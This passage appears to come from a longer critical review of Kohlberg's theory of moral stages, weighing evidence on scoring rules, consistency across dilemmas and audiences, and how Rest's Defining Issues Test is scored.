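The rater could match this boy's answer to at least two of the manual's entries on law, both listed in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001). Number 11 belongs to the transition between Stages 2 and 3, and number 25 belongs to Stage 4. The choice depends on what the boy means by chaos, which is why the interviewer keeps asking "why?". The lower entry is probably closer if he means that the shops would soon be empty, and the higher one if he means that a society can't work when each person decides which laws apply to him.

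The first three steps sort answers by content so that the last two can compare answers with similar content but different form. In practice, the steps don't fully separate the two. Theo Dawson's *Layers of Structure* (Jean Piaget Society, 2001) points out that the model judgements are also full of content. Skilled raters learn to look past the particular concepts to features such as whose perspective the speaker takes, but the score still depends on how closely an answer resembles the manual's examples on the same issue.

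### What the team found

The averages for the whole group look much as Kohlberg predicted. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the data, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 rises and then falls, Stage 4 increases steadily into young adulthood, and Stage 5 also increases but stays rare. Rest could have accepted all of this, because the curves would look the same if every boy used a mixture of stages and gradually changed the proportions.

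The records of individual boys are more useful. None of them skipped a stage between one interview and the next, and scores fell in only about one comparison in twenty. The rarity of falls is better evidence than the absence of skipping, because random changes would lower scores about as often as raise them. A boy who goes from Stage 2 to Stage 4 in twenty years moves less than half a stage between interviews, so he is unlikely to skip a stage in one interval, whatever the mechanism behind his development.

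But this result came only after Kohlberg had changed the scoring. Boom and colleagues recount that when college students seemed to return to Stage 2, he at first explained such dips by adding a relativistic phase, "Stage 4½". After rewriting the scoring manual, he and his colleagues said that the extra stage was no longer necessary. They may well have been right that the old manual mistook students' cynical talk for childish reasoning. Still, the absence of backward steps is weaker evidence for Kohlberg's theory, which predicts none, because he revised the measure after seeing some.

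The team reported that an average of 67% of a person's judgements fell at a single stage, and that 99% fell at that stage or an adjacent one. Only 9% of people had more than a tenth of their reasoning at a third stage. In 1971, Kohlberg had estimated the single-stage share at about half. The new manual was introduced between the two estimates, so its scoring rules may explain part of the rise.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

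"The same or an adjacent stage" is a generous standard. On a five-stage scale, 13 of the 25 possible pairs of scores (52%) meet it, five because they are identical and eight because they are one stage apart. Few teenagers score at Stage 1 or Stage 5, so even 52% understates how easy the standard is to meet. If both scores lie between Stages 2 and 4, seven of the nine possible pairs (78%) meet it, all except 2 with 4 and 4 with 2.

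The stages are not equally common either. In a group of teenagers, 20% of answers might fall at Stage 2, 50% at Stage 3 and 30% at Stage 4. If nobody in the group were consistent, each person's score on each issue would be a random draw from those proportions. Two scores from the same person would then fail the standard only if one were at Stage 2 and the other at Stage 4, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 12%. The other 88% of pairs would look consistent.

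Chance also inflates the share of a person's scores that fall at a single stage. If each person in this group gets six scores, one for each issue, chance alone would put an average of 58% of a person's scores at one stage. Kohlberg's 67% is only nine percentage points higher.

The figure for third stages is the least quoted of the three, but it seems to be much better evidence for a structured whole than the other two, as long as the scoring did not produce it. In the imaginary group, about 62% of people would have scores at all three stages, and so at least a sixth of their reasoning at a third stage. In Kohlberg's sample, only 9% had more than a tenth there. The comparison is rough, because luck could also produce a low figure if all boys of the same age drew on the same two adjacent stages. But that pattern would already be a good part of what Kohlberg claimed.

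### Rules that remove variation

When someone expresses the same idea at two levels of maturity, raters score only the more mature version. The boy in the example might say early on that the shops would be empty, and later that laws hold a society together. Both remarks are about what stealing does to the group, so the rater would score only the second, and the boy's record would contain just one of the two kinds of reasoning he used.

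Kohlberg could justify this rule from his theory. If a higher stage absorbs the lower one, the earlier remark is an incomplete form of the later one, and the rater learns nothing new from it. However, this justification uses one of his claims, that higher stages absorb lower ones, to decide what counts as evidence for another, that each person reasons from a single stage. Someone who doubted both claims would want to see the discarded remarks.

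Under a second rule, a stage counts towards the overall score for an interview only if it accounts for at least 25% of the reasoning. An interview with 52% of its reasoning at Stage 3, 24% at Stage 2 and 24% at Stage 4 is therefore scored as pure Stage 3, although nearly half of the reasoning is at other stages. This rule doesn't affect percentages of individual judgements, such as the 67%, but it does affect comparisons between whole interviews. If a boy's Stage 2 reasoning grew from 5% to 24% in four years, he would have moved some way backwards, but his overall stage would be the same.

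Defenders of the interview reply that Kohlberg designed it to find the best reasoning a person has available, just as an athletics official measures how high someone can jump by recording only their best jump. On this view, scorers aren't hiding variation when they disregard a boy's first remark about empty shops in favor of better reasoning he gives later.

This is a reasonable defence, but if it is right, the results show only that a person's best reasoning about law is about as advanced as their best reasoning about promises. That is still a substantial finding, since the two could easily have differed. It does not show that people use their best reasoning in both cases when nobody is asking for reasons, which researchers have had to test with other dilemmas and other audiences. A dentist might explain patients' rights very well when pressed and still treat a signed form as enough on an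 ordinary working day.

### Where the manual came from

The team built the manual partly from the interviews it was later used to score. According to Dawson, they took seven sets of interviews from the study, each covering all six rounds. They gave every interview one overall stage, after long discussion and with the help of an earlier scoring system. They then took the manual's examples from the answers to the individual dilemmas.

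This could have built some consistency into the measure. Suppose one of the seven boys reasoned in an advanced way about law and a simple way about promises. His interview would get an overall stage somewhere in between, and both answers might then enter the manual as examples of that stage. Any other boy who was uneven in the same way would then look consistent. This may not have happened much, since the team could also check answers against theoretical definitions of the stages. But they had refined those definitions as new rounds of interviews came in from the same group of boys. The other 51 boys are therefore a better test than the seven, though not a fully independent one.

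Crain reports that different raters agreed closely when they scored the same interviews. Trained people can therefore apply a manual in the same way, but a different manual might give different stages.

Lynn Gableman Rupp's 1996 dissertation, *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview*, suggests how much scores depend on the edition of the scoring manual. Rupp interviewed 70 high school students, scored the transcripts with the 1979 manual, and several years later scored them again with the 1987 manual, which had more criterion judgements. The level of reasoning changed for 48% of the students, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.73. Most of the changes were at Stage 3 and in the transition from Stage 2 to Stage 3. Some may reflect changes in how Rupp scored over the years, but this much disagreement between two scorings of the same transcripts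 makes small differences between a person's scores on two issues hard to interpret.

### Moral stages or complex thinking?

Dawson and her colleagues compared Kohlberg's scoring with a system developed by Michael Commons, which scores the "hierarchical complexity" of an argument rather than its moral ideas. Raters judge how abstract the argument's concepts are, and whether the speaker only defines an idea, links it to another or coordinates several at once. They can use the same scale for an argument about the Heinz dilemma or about what makes a good education.

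In one study, 378 moral judgement interviews with people aged 5 to 86 were scored using both systems. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 after correction for measurement error. Dawson concludes that the systems largely measure the same thing.

If so, people may get similar stages on different issues because they explain everything, including promises and property, equally well. The "whole" would then be real, but it would belong to their thinking in general, and consistent scores would be little evidence that they apply the same *moral* principles. Kohlberg accepted that moral reasoning needs a certain level of logical ability but regarded moral reasoning as a separate structure. The correlation alone doesn't refute him, because the sample ranges from small children to adults, who differ in nearly everything. In such a group, a vocabulary test would probably also track moral stage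 rather well. Comparing adults of similar education would be more informative.

Another of these studies, by Dawson and Kay, used 637 interviews and measured consistency more directly, as the distance between the highest and lowest stage a person receives. For people whose average was at Stage 3, 4 or 5, the mean distance was between 0.60 and 0.85 of a stage. In the imaginary group of wholly inconsistent teenagers, it would be about 1.6 stages. Real people are clearly more consistent than that, at least once the raters have left out the less mature versions of their ideas. But they vary more than they would if each had a single stage and the raters made no errors.

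Scores for people at Stages 1 and 2 were more scattered, with a mean distance of a full stage. Dawson and Kay considered whether children's reasoning is really less unified or the manual describes the lower stages badly. They favoured the second explanation, with good reason. They rated the complexity of 219 of the manual's criterion judgements and found that about a quarter of those for Stages 1 and 2 did not have the complexity typical of their stage. Most of the misplaced Stage 2 entries already used abstraction typical of higher stages. Kohlberg's youngest boys were ten, which is about the age when abstract ideas emerge, so he had few examples of how younger children think. The manual is therefore probably responsible for part of the inconsistency at the lower stages.

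### Do other people put the stages in the same order?

The rule that keeps only the most mature version of an idea assumes that a higher stage is a better version of a lower one. Following people over time can't establish this. Boom and colleagues tested whether people see higher stages as better by asking them to rank reasons.

Researchers gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students three sets of nine statements from Kohlberg's manual. Each set had one statement for each of the five stages and each of the four transitions between them. The first set argued against stealing the drug for Heinz's wife, the second was about keeping a promise, and the third argued for stealing the drug. All nine statements in a set supported the same choice. The researchers kept them similar in length and checked that the higher-stage statements did not simply have more complicated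 sentences. Participants sorted each set from the most simplistic statement to the wisest, whether or not they agreed with the choice. The researchers avoided the word "moral" because it made Dutch students think of old-fashioned precepts.

The average correlation between people's rankings and Kohlberg's order was 0.59 in the first group of Dutch students and 0.34 among the Russian fourteen-year-olds, compared with about zero if people had sorted at random. Boom and colleagues then estimated the distances between statements that best fitted the rankings, to find out which statements people could tell apart. The university students clearly separated the main stages up to Stage 4, and the high school students up to Stage 3. Above those stages, the differences were not significant.

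Boom and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They thought people move to a new stage by noticing what is wrong with their present one, so people should recognise the weaknesses of stages they have left behind but have trouble ranking those they have not reached. The researchers gave most participants a separate multiple-choice test of moral development and divided them into three groups by score. The average correlation with Kohlberg's order rose from 0.33 in the lowest group to 0.48 in the middle and 0.62 in the highest, and the higher groups could distinguish more of the higher stages. Verbal ability may also explain some of this, though the researchers doubted that it explained much.

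The results show less consistency across cases. Only 2 of the 749 participants produced the same ranking in all three sets. This test is very strict, because nine statements can be ordered in 362,880 ways and a single swap is enough to fail. But the content of the statements clearly mattered. The first Dutch group's correlation was 0.64 for the reasons in favour of stealing the drug and 0.49 for the reasons against it, although both sets were about Heinz. The fourteen-year-olds' rankings of the reasons against stealing were especially irregular. One Stage 3 statement stood out, and it was the only one in the task that appealed to authority and important people. An order that is clear in the averages of several hundred people can be quite weak in one person's rankings.

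This may help explain why studies of the DIT disagree about the order of the stages. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated an earlier analysis with 234 people in three age groups and found no clear order. *Stages of moral judgment development* used 55,319 cases and found that the order in the data fitted Kohlberg's model well.

The sorting task gives the scoring rule some independent support at the lower stages, because most students, like a rater applying the rule, would choose a Stage 4 version of a remark over a Stage 2 version. There is much less support for preferring Stage 5 to Stage 4, which is the step from conventional to postconventional reasoning. Boom and colleagues suggest that few undergraduates had developed far enough to see the difference. The psychologist Nicholas Emler has argued instead that the two stages differ in politics,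 with conservatives preferring Stage 4 arguments and liberals preferring Stage 5 arguments. To rule this out, Boom and colleagues would have needed a group of older people who reasoned at Stage 5, including some conservatives.

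## What happens when the dilemma or the audience changes

People may reason consistently when they tell an interviewer what Heinz should do, but reason quite differently about whether to drive home after a few drinks. From about 1990, the psychologist Dennis Krebs and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada studied this by changing the dilemma, and sometimes also the listener or the place.

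In *The Structural Flexibility of Moral Judgment* (1991), Krebs, Denton and colleagues gave 60 adults two of Kohlberg's dilemmas, plus one about helping and one about drunk driving. They gave each person a moral maturity score on each dilemma, which is a weighted average of the stages the person used, on a scale where 300 means pure Stage 3 and 400 means pure Stage 4. They also used Kohlberg's scale of nine "substages", one for each of the five stages and one for each transition between them.

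| Dilemma | Mean maturity score | People at the same substage as on Kohlberg's dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kohlberg's two dilemmas | 324 and 327 | 48% (one compared with the other) |
| Helping | 284 | 28% |
| Drunk driving | 247 | 9% |

On Kohlberg's dilemmas, the average adult scored about a quarter of the way from Stage 3 to Stage 4. On drunk driving, the average was nearly 80 points lower, about halfway between Stages 2 and 3. Roughly speaking, people talked about good motives and the needs of society when they discussed Kohlberg's dilemmas, but talked more about fines and favours when they discussed drunk driving.

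To judge how strongly the 9% counts against the structured whole, we should compare it with 48%, not 100%, because more than half the participants changed substage even between two dilemmas that Kohlberg had designed to measure the same thing. Some of that movement must be scoring error, and some must come from the details of the two stories. The type of dilemma can explain only the further fall from 48% to 9%, which is still very large.

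### Keeping one's rank while scoring lower

Scores on the different types of dilemma correlated at between 0.32 and 0.51. Scores can drop this far and still correlate because a correlation doesn't depend on averages. Suppose three people score 380, 330 and 280 on a Kohlberg dilemma, and each scores 80 points lower on drunk driving, at 300, 250 and 200. The correlation is 1, because they have kept their order and their distances from each other, even though each has dropped two substages.

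The real participants' rankings were much less consistent than that. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.51 means that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher on one type of dilemma also scores higher on the other about 67% of the time. For a correlation of 0.32, the figure is about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unreliable scores would explain part of this. In Rupp's dissertation, two scorings of the same transcripts correlated at only 0.73. If every score here were that reliable, the true correlations would be about 0.44 to 0.70. This correction is crude, but it suggests that people reason somewhat consistently across types of dilemma, though much less consistently than they would if each person reasoned at a single stage.

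These results also conflict with Kohlberg's less than it seems. According to Wark (1996), in *Real-Life Moral Judgment*, 91% of Kohlberg's participants reasoned at the same or an adjacent stage across all nine of his dilemmas. By that standard, the average adult in the 1991 experiment was consistent too, because scores of 325 and 284 are both nearest to Stage 3, and 247 is only just closer to Stage 2. The drop in scores mostly disappears when they are rounded to whole stages.

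A defender of Kohlberg might also blame the scoring. The manual was written for Kohlberg's own stories, so raters have to adapt it to drunk driving and might miss advanced reasoning because the manual has no similar example. This objection is hard to dismiss, and it applies to nearly every study of this kind.

### Changing the listener

In 1992, Jeremy Carpendale and Krebs published an experiment that varied the audience as well as the dilemma. They gave 40 people two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and two about business decisions, one involving the sale of a business and the other free trade. Half addressed their answers to a business audience and half to a philosophical one.

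People reasoned at a higher stage on Kohlberg's dilemmas than on the business ones. On one of the business dilemmas, people addressing a business audience discussed it in terms of how business works, while those addressing philosophers treated it as a philosophical problem and reasoned at a higher stage. The other business dilemma drew low-stage reasoning with either audience.

This is some of the best evidence in the dispute, because the audience changed while the dilemma and the scoring manual stayed the same. If the raters were bad at scoring business talk, they should have been equally bad at it for both audiences, unless philosophical vocabulary itself raised the scores. That is possible, but people probably also chose what to talk about according to who they thought was asking.

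Carpendale and Krebs also looked at what people decided. Those who made more selfish choices on the business dilemmas reasoned about them at a lower stage, but their scores on Kohlberg's test showed no significant relation to how selfish they were. With only 40 people, the experiment could easily have missed a weak relation. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a person's reasoning about the Heinz dilemma predicts how they would sell a business.

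Krebs's group also tested people outside the university. In *Social Drinking, Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior*, Denton gave 20 men and 20 women who were out drinking two Kohlberg dilemmas and one about drinking and driving. Wark lists the published version of this study, by Denton and Krebs (1990), among several in which people reasoned at a significantly lower stage about other dilemmas than about Kohlberg's. Alcohol can't easily explain this gap, since the same drinkers discussed both kinds of dilemma. It would have to impair their thinking about driving more than their thinking about Heinz. The possibility that they would soon be driving home themselves seems a likelier cause.

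### Dilemmas from people's own lives

Few people will have to decide whether to steal a cancer drug, so several researchers asked participants to describe moral problems they had faced. In an earlier thesis, *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, Wark asked 110 undergraduates for one impersonal and one personal dilemma and gave them a short form of Kohlberg's test. The students reasoned at a lower stage about real dilemmas than about hypothetical ones, and at a lower stage about personal dilemmas than impersonal ones.

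Wark and Krebs (1996) then sorted such dilemmas by type. Impersonal problems about classic issues, such as abortion, war and euthanasia, drew reasoning around the transition between Stages 3 and 4 or above, much as Kohlberg's dilemmas did. Personal problems about loyalty or helping drew Stage 3 reasoning. Problems about temptation, or about how to react when someone else had done wrong, drew reasoning at Stage 2 or in the transition to Stage 3.

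Kohlberg's scores therefore carried over to some dilemmas that he had not written. But euthanasia and capital punishment are close to the subjects of his own stories, so his scoring manual may fit them unusually well.

Wark reports that 85% of the participants made judgements spanning three to six substages. Kohlberg allowed for some of this spread, since a person moving from Stage 3 to Stage 4 may use both stages and the transition between them, which makes three substages. The 25% who spanned five or more are the main difficulty for his theory, because they used reasoning at least two whole stages apart.

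In 1987, Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Shelley Trevethan found instead that people's reasoning about Kohlberg's dilemmas was largely consistent with their reasoning about real ones. Wark fairly lists this among the studies that support Kohlberg. There are at least two ways to reconcile it with the findings from Simon Fraser. Walker's group interviewed children as well as their parents, and a wide age range makes any two measures of moral reasoning look more closely related. Participants also chose which real dilemmas to report. If most people report a problem about a friend or a family member, they will reason at about Stage 3, which is close to where many adults score on Kohlberg's test. People who had reported a temptation to cheat might have looked much less consistent.

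Letting people choose their own dilemmas had already complicated another dispute. Carol Gilligan held that women tend to think about moral problems in terms of care and men in terms of justice. When she and Jane Attanucci asked people for dilemmas from their own lives, most participants favoured one or the other, mostly as she had predicted. However, each person was discussing a different problem. Wark and Krebs found that five times as many women as men reported problems about loyalty or helping, and that both sexes talked about care when discussing these problems. When they compared women and men discussing similar problems, the difference disappeared. Only 8.5% of the participants got the same score for care and justice on all three of their dilemmas.

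Evidence from the Israeli researcher Ruth Linn is also mixed. Wark counts her study of soldiers who disobeyed orders during the Lebanon war as support for Kohlberg, and her study of striking physicians as evidence against him. Two studies are limited evidence, but the contrast makes sense.

The soldiers were deciding whether to obey the state, which is the kind of question Kohlberg's dilemmas are about, while the physicians had their own pay and working conditions at stake.

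### Insurance apprentices

Klaus Beck and his colleagues at the University of Mainz asked whether people reason differently in different social roles. They suspected that someone might learn one morality for work and keep another for family and friends, which they called "moral segmentation". To test this, they followed apprentices in the German insurance industry, mostly in their late teens and early twenties. *Homogeneity of Moral Judgement?* (Minnameier, Heinrichs and colleagues, 1997) reports early results from two dilemmas, both set at work.

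In one story, a superior who is short of money asks an employee to falsify a sales report to increase the superior's commission. In the other, a widow asks an employee to pay out her late husband's life insurance quickly. The employee knows that the husband was seriously ill when he signed the contract and had not mentioned it. The researchers then varied both stories in parallel. For instance, the superior might be in danger of a fatal heart attack, and the widow might need the money for a vital operation.

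Of the 52 apprentices classified, 36 (69%) used different stages most often in the two stories. Kohlberg could say that many of them were between two stages. But if every apprentice were in transition and used two stages equally, chance would decide which stage they used more in each story, and only about half would differ between stories. The gap between half and 69% is hard to attribute to chance in a group of this size. Either many apprentices used more than two stages, or the two stories systematically drew different kinds of reasoning.

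Even when the same values were in conflict in both parallel versions, between 50% and 70% of the apprentices changed stage, depending on the conflict. So it mattered whose life was at stake, or what the employee's relationship to that person was, as well as that a life was at stake. Apprentices who had the same main stage in both stories were also more consistent when the researchers compared one conflict at a time.

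Beck's group planned to follow apprentices for up to six years because a single round of questionnaires can't show whether a person's mixture of stages is lasting or temporary. Looking back on the project, Bienengräber (2022) concludes that it refuted Kohlberg's claim of a structured whole, because people's justifications varied with the context of the decision. That conclusion is fair for the strict version of the claim, but it doesn't explain why the justifications varied.

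### Can people do better than they did?

Kohlberg usually defended his theory by distinguishing competence from performance. On this view, the drunk-driving scores show only that people don't always use the best reasoning his interview can draw out of them.

Krebs's group replied that Kohlberg's own account of development rules this out. As Wark puts the argument, if each new stage transforms and displaces the last, people can no longer fall back on older forms of reasoning. This overstates Kohlberg's view, since he thought that people still understand lower-stage reasons and merely find them less convincing. Still, it is odd that so many adults keep offering reasons that do not convince them. Without displacement, Kohlberg's view is hard to distinguish from Rest's layer-cake model, at least below a person's highest stage.

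Minnameier and colleagues made a different objection. Occasional lapses should occur more or less at random, so a person who always reasons at a lower stage about the same kind of situation may be unable to do any better there. Piaget had suggested something similar about logical thinking. In a passage quoted in *Autonomy in Heterogeneity?* (Beck, Dransfeld and colleagues, 2000), he proposed that young adults reach formal thinking "in different areas according to their aptitudes and their professional specializations".

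The random-lapse test seems too strict, because performance can fall for systematic reasons, as when tired people walk slowly every evening. A better test is to change something that could not give anyone a new ability and see whether their reasoning improves. Carpendale and Krebs came close to this when they changed the audience. People who spoke to philosophers reasoned at a higher stage about one of the business dilemmas. Being told who is listening can't teach anyone a new stage, so Kohlberg's defence looks right for that dilemma. Changing the audience made no difference for the other business dilemma, so people may have lacked better reasons or may have seen no use for them.

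The defence clearly implies that scores in other settings should never be higher than scores on Kohlberg's test. Beck and colleagues cite a study by Kohlberg in which nurses scored higher on hospital dilemmas than on the standard ones, while delinquents scored lower on prison dilemmas. Both groups knew these settings well, so familiarity alone can't account for the difference. Nurses may have learned concepts for thinking about patients that have no counterpart among prisoners, or prisoners may have learned that appeals to fairness don't help them. Either way, the standard interview did not elicit the nurses' best reasoning.

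Beck and colleagues therefore ask how anyone could ever identify a person's competence, because a different story might have brought out better reasoning. They also point out that if the interview is meant to find someone's best reasoning, it is strange to summarise it by the stage the person used most often rather than the highest stage they used.

### How a dilemma "pulls" for certain reasons

Krebs and his colleagues proposed an interactional model. Like Rest, they thought that people keep their old forms of reasoning as they develop new ones. Development limits how advanced people's reasoning can be, but within that limit, the form they use depends largely on the dilemma, how they interpret it and what they want to achieve by speaking.

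Kohlberg's team had already noticed that the three versions of the interview gave "slightly different pulls for certain stages", and corrected the scores with a conversion formula. Brian de Vries and Walker found a similar pull within a single topic when they asked adults about the death penalty. Both supporters and opponents reasoned at a higher stage about conscience than about punishment.

Predicting which stage of reasoning a dilemma will draw is much harder. Two German researchers, Reuss and Becker, predicted that issues such as law, punishment and authority would draw different stages from issues such as life, conscience and contract, but their data did not support this. Without such predictions, the interactional model risks explaining any result after the fact, since a researcher can always say that a dilemma that drew Stage 2 reasoning must be the kind that draws it.

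According to the model, people also contribute something of their own. Wark tested this by giving 60 students the same descriptions of six common dilemmas and asking them to list the main issues in each. The answers depended on both the dilemma and the student. People facing the same dilemma may therefore use different reasons partly because they disagree about its main issues.

Krebs and Denton took the argument further in *Toward a More Pragmatic Approach to Morality* (2005). They concluded that Kohlberg's model was a poor guide to everyday moral decisions and set out eleven propositions for a new one. In their view, people make moral judgements largely to get themselves and others to uphold forms of cooperation that serve their interests. They treated a moral judgement less as the conclusion of an argument, as Kohlberg had, and more as part of a social exchange, in which the speaker may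 be trying to persuade someone or to excuse what they have already decided to do.

John Gibbs, who had helped develop Kohlberg's scoring system, replied the following year in *Should Kohlberg's Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality Be Replaced With a More Pragmatic Approach?* (Gibbs, 2006). He agreed that Kohlberg's model was inadequate and noted that many neo-Kohlbergians thought so too. But he called replacing it "at best premature" when Krebs and Denton had not properly considered attempts to improve it, such as Rest's schemas. He also thought they had underestimated how strongly moral stages relate to behaviour, including sudden behaviour in emergencies.

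The point about Rest is strong because he expected people's reasoning to vary between dilemmas, which counts against the idea that each person reasons at a single stage. Carpendale and Krebs themselves said in 1992 that his model fitted their results. The point about emergencies matters because someone who jumps into a river to save a stranger has no time to compose a justification or consider an audience. If people at higher stages are more likely to jump, their moral understanding must affect what they do as well as what they say.

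Krebs and Denton replied in *Explanatory Limitations of Cognitive-Developmental Approaches to Morality* (2006). They repeated that people keep their older forms of reasoning and use them on the problems those forms can handle. "Simple problems can be solved perfectly adequately with simple forms of thought," they wrote. Rest could have agreed with that, so the remaining dispute was mainly about whether self-interest and persuasion should be central or peripheral to a theory of moral judgement.

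### Is a simpler reason a worse one?

If Krebs and Denton are right about simple problems, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone has failed to apply their principles. Beck and colleagues describe a similar suggestion by the psychologist Georg Lind, that the highest principle may not be the appropriate one and that people choose whichever principle best fits the problem.

In a dilemma about drunk driving, "I could lose my licence" is a Stage 2 reason, and on most evenings it is enough to keep someone from driving. It no longer applies on a quiet road with no police, where the driver is still a danger to anyone walking home. Someone with no other reason would drive there, while someone who also cares about the pedestrian would not. But the second person may have mentioned only the licence in the original dilemma because that seemed to settle the matter. Both would then get the same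 low score, and an interviewer could tell them apart only by asking what they would do if there were no police.

The story of the widow shows that people's reasoning can vary between versions of a dilemma in different ways. One employee might pay the widow out of sympathy when she is charming and poor, but hold her to the contract when she is arrogant. Another might hold her to the contract in both versions but pay if she needed an operation to survive, because a life comes before property. Both employees change the kind of reason they give, so both would count as inconsistent. But the first is responding to the widow's manners, which have no bearing on what the company owes her. The second is responding to a threat to her life, which most moral principles would treat as relevant, and could explain the difference to a colleague.

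The business dilemmas give some reason to question how often people are like the second employee. In Carpendale and Krebs's experiment, simpler reasons went with more selfish choices, which would have no obvious explanation if people used simpler reasons only because the problems were simple. People may have reasoned poorly and so chosen selfishly, or chosen selfishly and then found a reason to match. A businessperson could object that hard bargaining is legitimate when both sides know the rules. That would excuse some selfish choices, but hardly hiding something the buyer needs to know.

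Beck and colleagues use Rest's theory to distinguish vertical development, in which people acquire a more advanced schema, from horizontal development, in which they start using it in more contexts. An apprentice might understand fairness well among friends but take years to apply it at the claims desk. On the co-development claim, applying the principle there should also change the principle. Krebs's experiments can't test this because they compare different dilemmas at about the same time. To detect the change, researchers would have to follow people as they began applying a principle in unfamiliar work.

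## What a recognition test shows: the Defining Issues Test

People taking Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT) pick out reasons instead of composing their own, so researchers can give thousands of them the same questions. But for the same reason, a high score means something different from a high stage in an interview.

Rest first published the test in 1974, with six stories, including the Heinz dilemma. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a second version with five newer stories.

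### Answering one dilemma

In one of the newer stories, Mustaq Singh's family is close to starvation in a village in northern India. A rich man is hoarding food until the price rises further, and Mustaq thinks about stealing a little from his warehouse. People first say, on a seven-point scale, how far they favour taking the food. They then rate the importance of 12 questions, from 1 (great) to 5 (none), and rank the four most important. The main scores exclude the first answer, so people who favour stealing and people who oppose it can get the same score.

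The 12 questions include whether a loving father would naturally steal for his family, whether people should uphold the community's laws, whether stealing would bring about more total good for everybody, and whether Mustaq knows a good recipe for tree-bark soup.

The test's items are all fragments. Rest's group wanted each one to contain just enough of an argument to activate a schema, so that the reader would fill in what was missing. For example, the question "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" may lead someone with a Postconventional schema to think of a village that expects starving people to respect property rules while offering them nothing in return. Someone without that schema may find the question vague and rate it low. If the items were complete arguments, people might agree with them just because they were well written.

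Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, compare this to an infant who sees part of an object and knows the rest is there. They also report that people take longer to rate items that do not fit the schema they are using. This supports the idea of schema activation, although people would also take longer to rate any sentence they found hard to follow.

### From rankings to a score

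The published version of the story doesn't label the questions by schema. Three of them look postconventional by Rest's definition: those about total good, the basis for cooperation, and whether laws are getting in the way of people's most basic claims. Another, about whether private property exists so that the rich can exploit the poor, probably doesn't count because it contains a condemnation of the existing order but no proposed ideal.

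Suppose someone ranks the questions like this:

| Rank | Question | Probable schema | Points towards P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | Are laws getting in the way of a basic claim? | Postconventional | 4 |
| 2nd | Wouldn't a loving father steal? | Personal Interests | 0 |
| 3rd | Would stealing bring about more total good? | Postconventional | 2 |
| 4th | Shouldn't people uphold the law? | Maintaining Norms | 0 |

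This person gets 6 of the 10 points for the story. If they score 4, 3, 5 and 0 on the other four stories, their total is 18 out of 50, for a P score of 36. When Rest's group gave the original test to a mixed sample of Americans, the average P score was 23 for ninth graders, 29 for new college students, 34 for college seniors and 54 for graduate and professional students.

Someone who ranked the items on the original test at random would score about 29 on average, or slightly more. The highest possible score is 95 because some stories have fewer than four postconventional items, and a maximum of 95 means that at least 21 of the 72 items are postconventional. The ninth graders scored below the chance average, which suggests that they were deliberately choosing other items. The new college students' average was almost exactly what chance would produce, so we can't tell from a score of 29 alone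 whether a person has mixed preferences or didn't read the questions.

The P score also ignores all the ratings. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, proposed the N2 score to make use of them. Georg Lind had noticed in the 1970s that the gap between people's ratings of high-stage and low-stage items grows between high school and college. Rest's group saw something similar in dental students who had taken an ethics course: they had come to favour postconventional items more and also to reject the simplest ones. The formula is:

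N2 = P + 3 × (M₅₆ − M₂₃) / SD

Here M₅₆ is the person's average rating of the Stage 5 and 6 items, M₂₃ is the average for Stages 2 and 3, and SD is the standard deviation of the person's ratings of all these items. Scorers have to reverse the ratings on the newer form so that higher numbers mean greater importance. Rest's group then rescaled the result to have the same mean and spread as P in a standard sample.

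Suppose two people rank the same items in every story, and both rate the postconventional items at 4.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. One rates the Personal Interests items at 2.3, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations, which adds 4.5. The other rates them at 3.8, which adds only 0.75. Both people get the same P score, although the second still finds personal stakes nearly as important as moral ideals. This part of the formula doesn't use the ratings of Maintaining Norms items.

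Rest and colleagues gave the second part a weight of three because it varied about a third as much as P, and they wanted the two parts to count about equally. But the second part, the difference divided by the standard deviation, rarely goes much above 2, so it can't vary a third as much as P if P runs from 0 to 95. Presumably P enters the formula on a smaller scale, such as average points per story.

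In a reanalysis of the main DIT studies, the average effect was 0.94 with N2 and 0.69 with P. Some of this advantage is probably luck, because Rest's group had tried dozens of formulas on existing data and kept the one that worked best. The sample of 200 new people for the second version of the test gives a fairer comparison. On the original stories, N2 correlated with education at 0.68 and P at 0.62. The researchers had also changed their rules for discarding questionnaires, so even this small improvement can't be attributed entirely to N2.

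### Questions that mean nothing

The soup recipe question is merely silly, but another of the 12 is deliberately meaningless: "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Rest's group scattered such items through the test to catch people who choose questions for their long words and lofty tone.

Scorers give these items points in the same way, from 4 for a first place to 1 for a fourth. Under the newer rules, they discard the questionnaire if the total is more than 10. A participant can therefore rank nonsense first in two stories (8 points) but not in three (12 points). Some participants had answered carelessly in other ways, such as filling in the answer sheet in the shape of a Christmas tree. Other checks catch people whose rankings contradict their ratings, or who give nearly every item the same rating.

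These checks can be too strict. In the sample of 200, the old rules removed 46 people, including 58% of the ninth graders, while the new ones removed only 8. The old rules excluded so many of the lowest scorers that the remaining scores varied less, which weakened the correlations.

The nonsense items rule out the explanation that people score high simply by choosing whatever sounds sophisticated. However, they can't be used to identify someone who heard about "social cooperation" in a civics class and knows it is the respectable answer, but has no idea what it implies for Mustaq.

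### Preferring principles and applying them

Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance in scores in samples ranging from junior high school students to people with doctorates. Such a wide range of education makes it look more important than it would among, say, college graduates alone. *Moral reasoning development norms for Defining Issue Test 2 (DIT2)* (2024) reports only a "general but not consistent trend" for scores to rise with education. Women had higher postconventional scores than men at every level of education. This counts against the old complaint that Kohlbergian theories favour men, though in earlier data gender accounted for less than half a percent of the variance.

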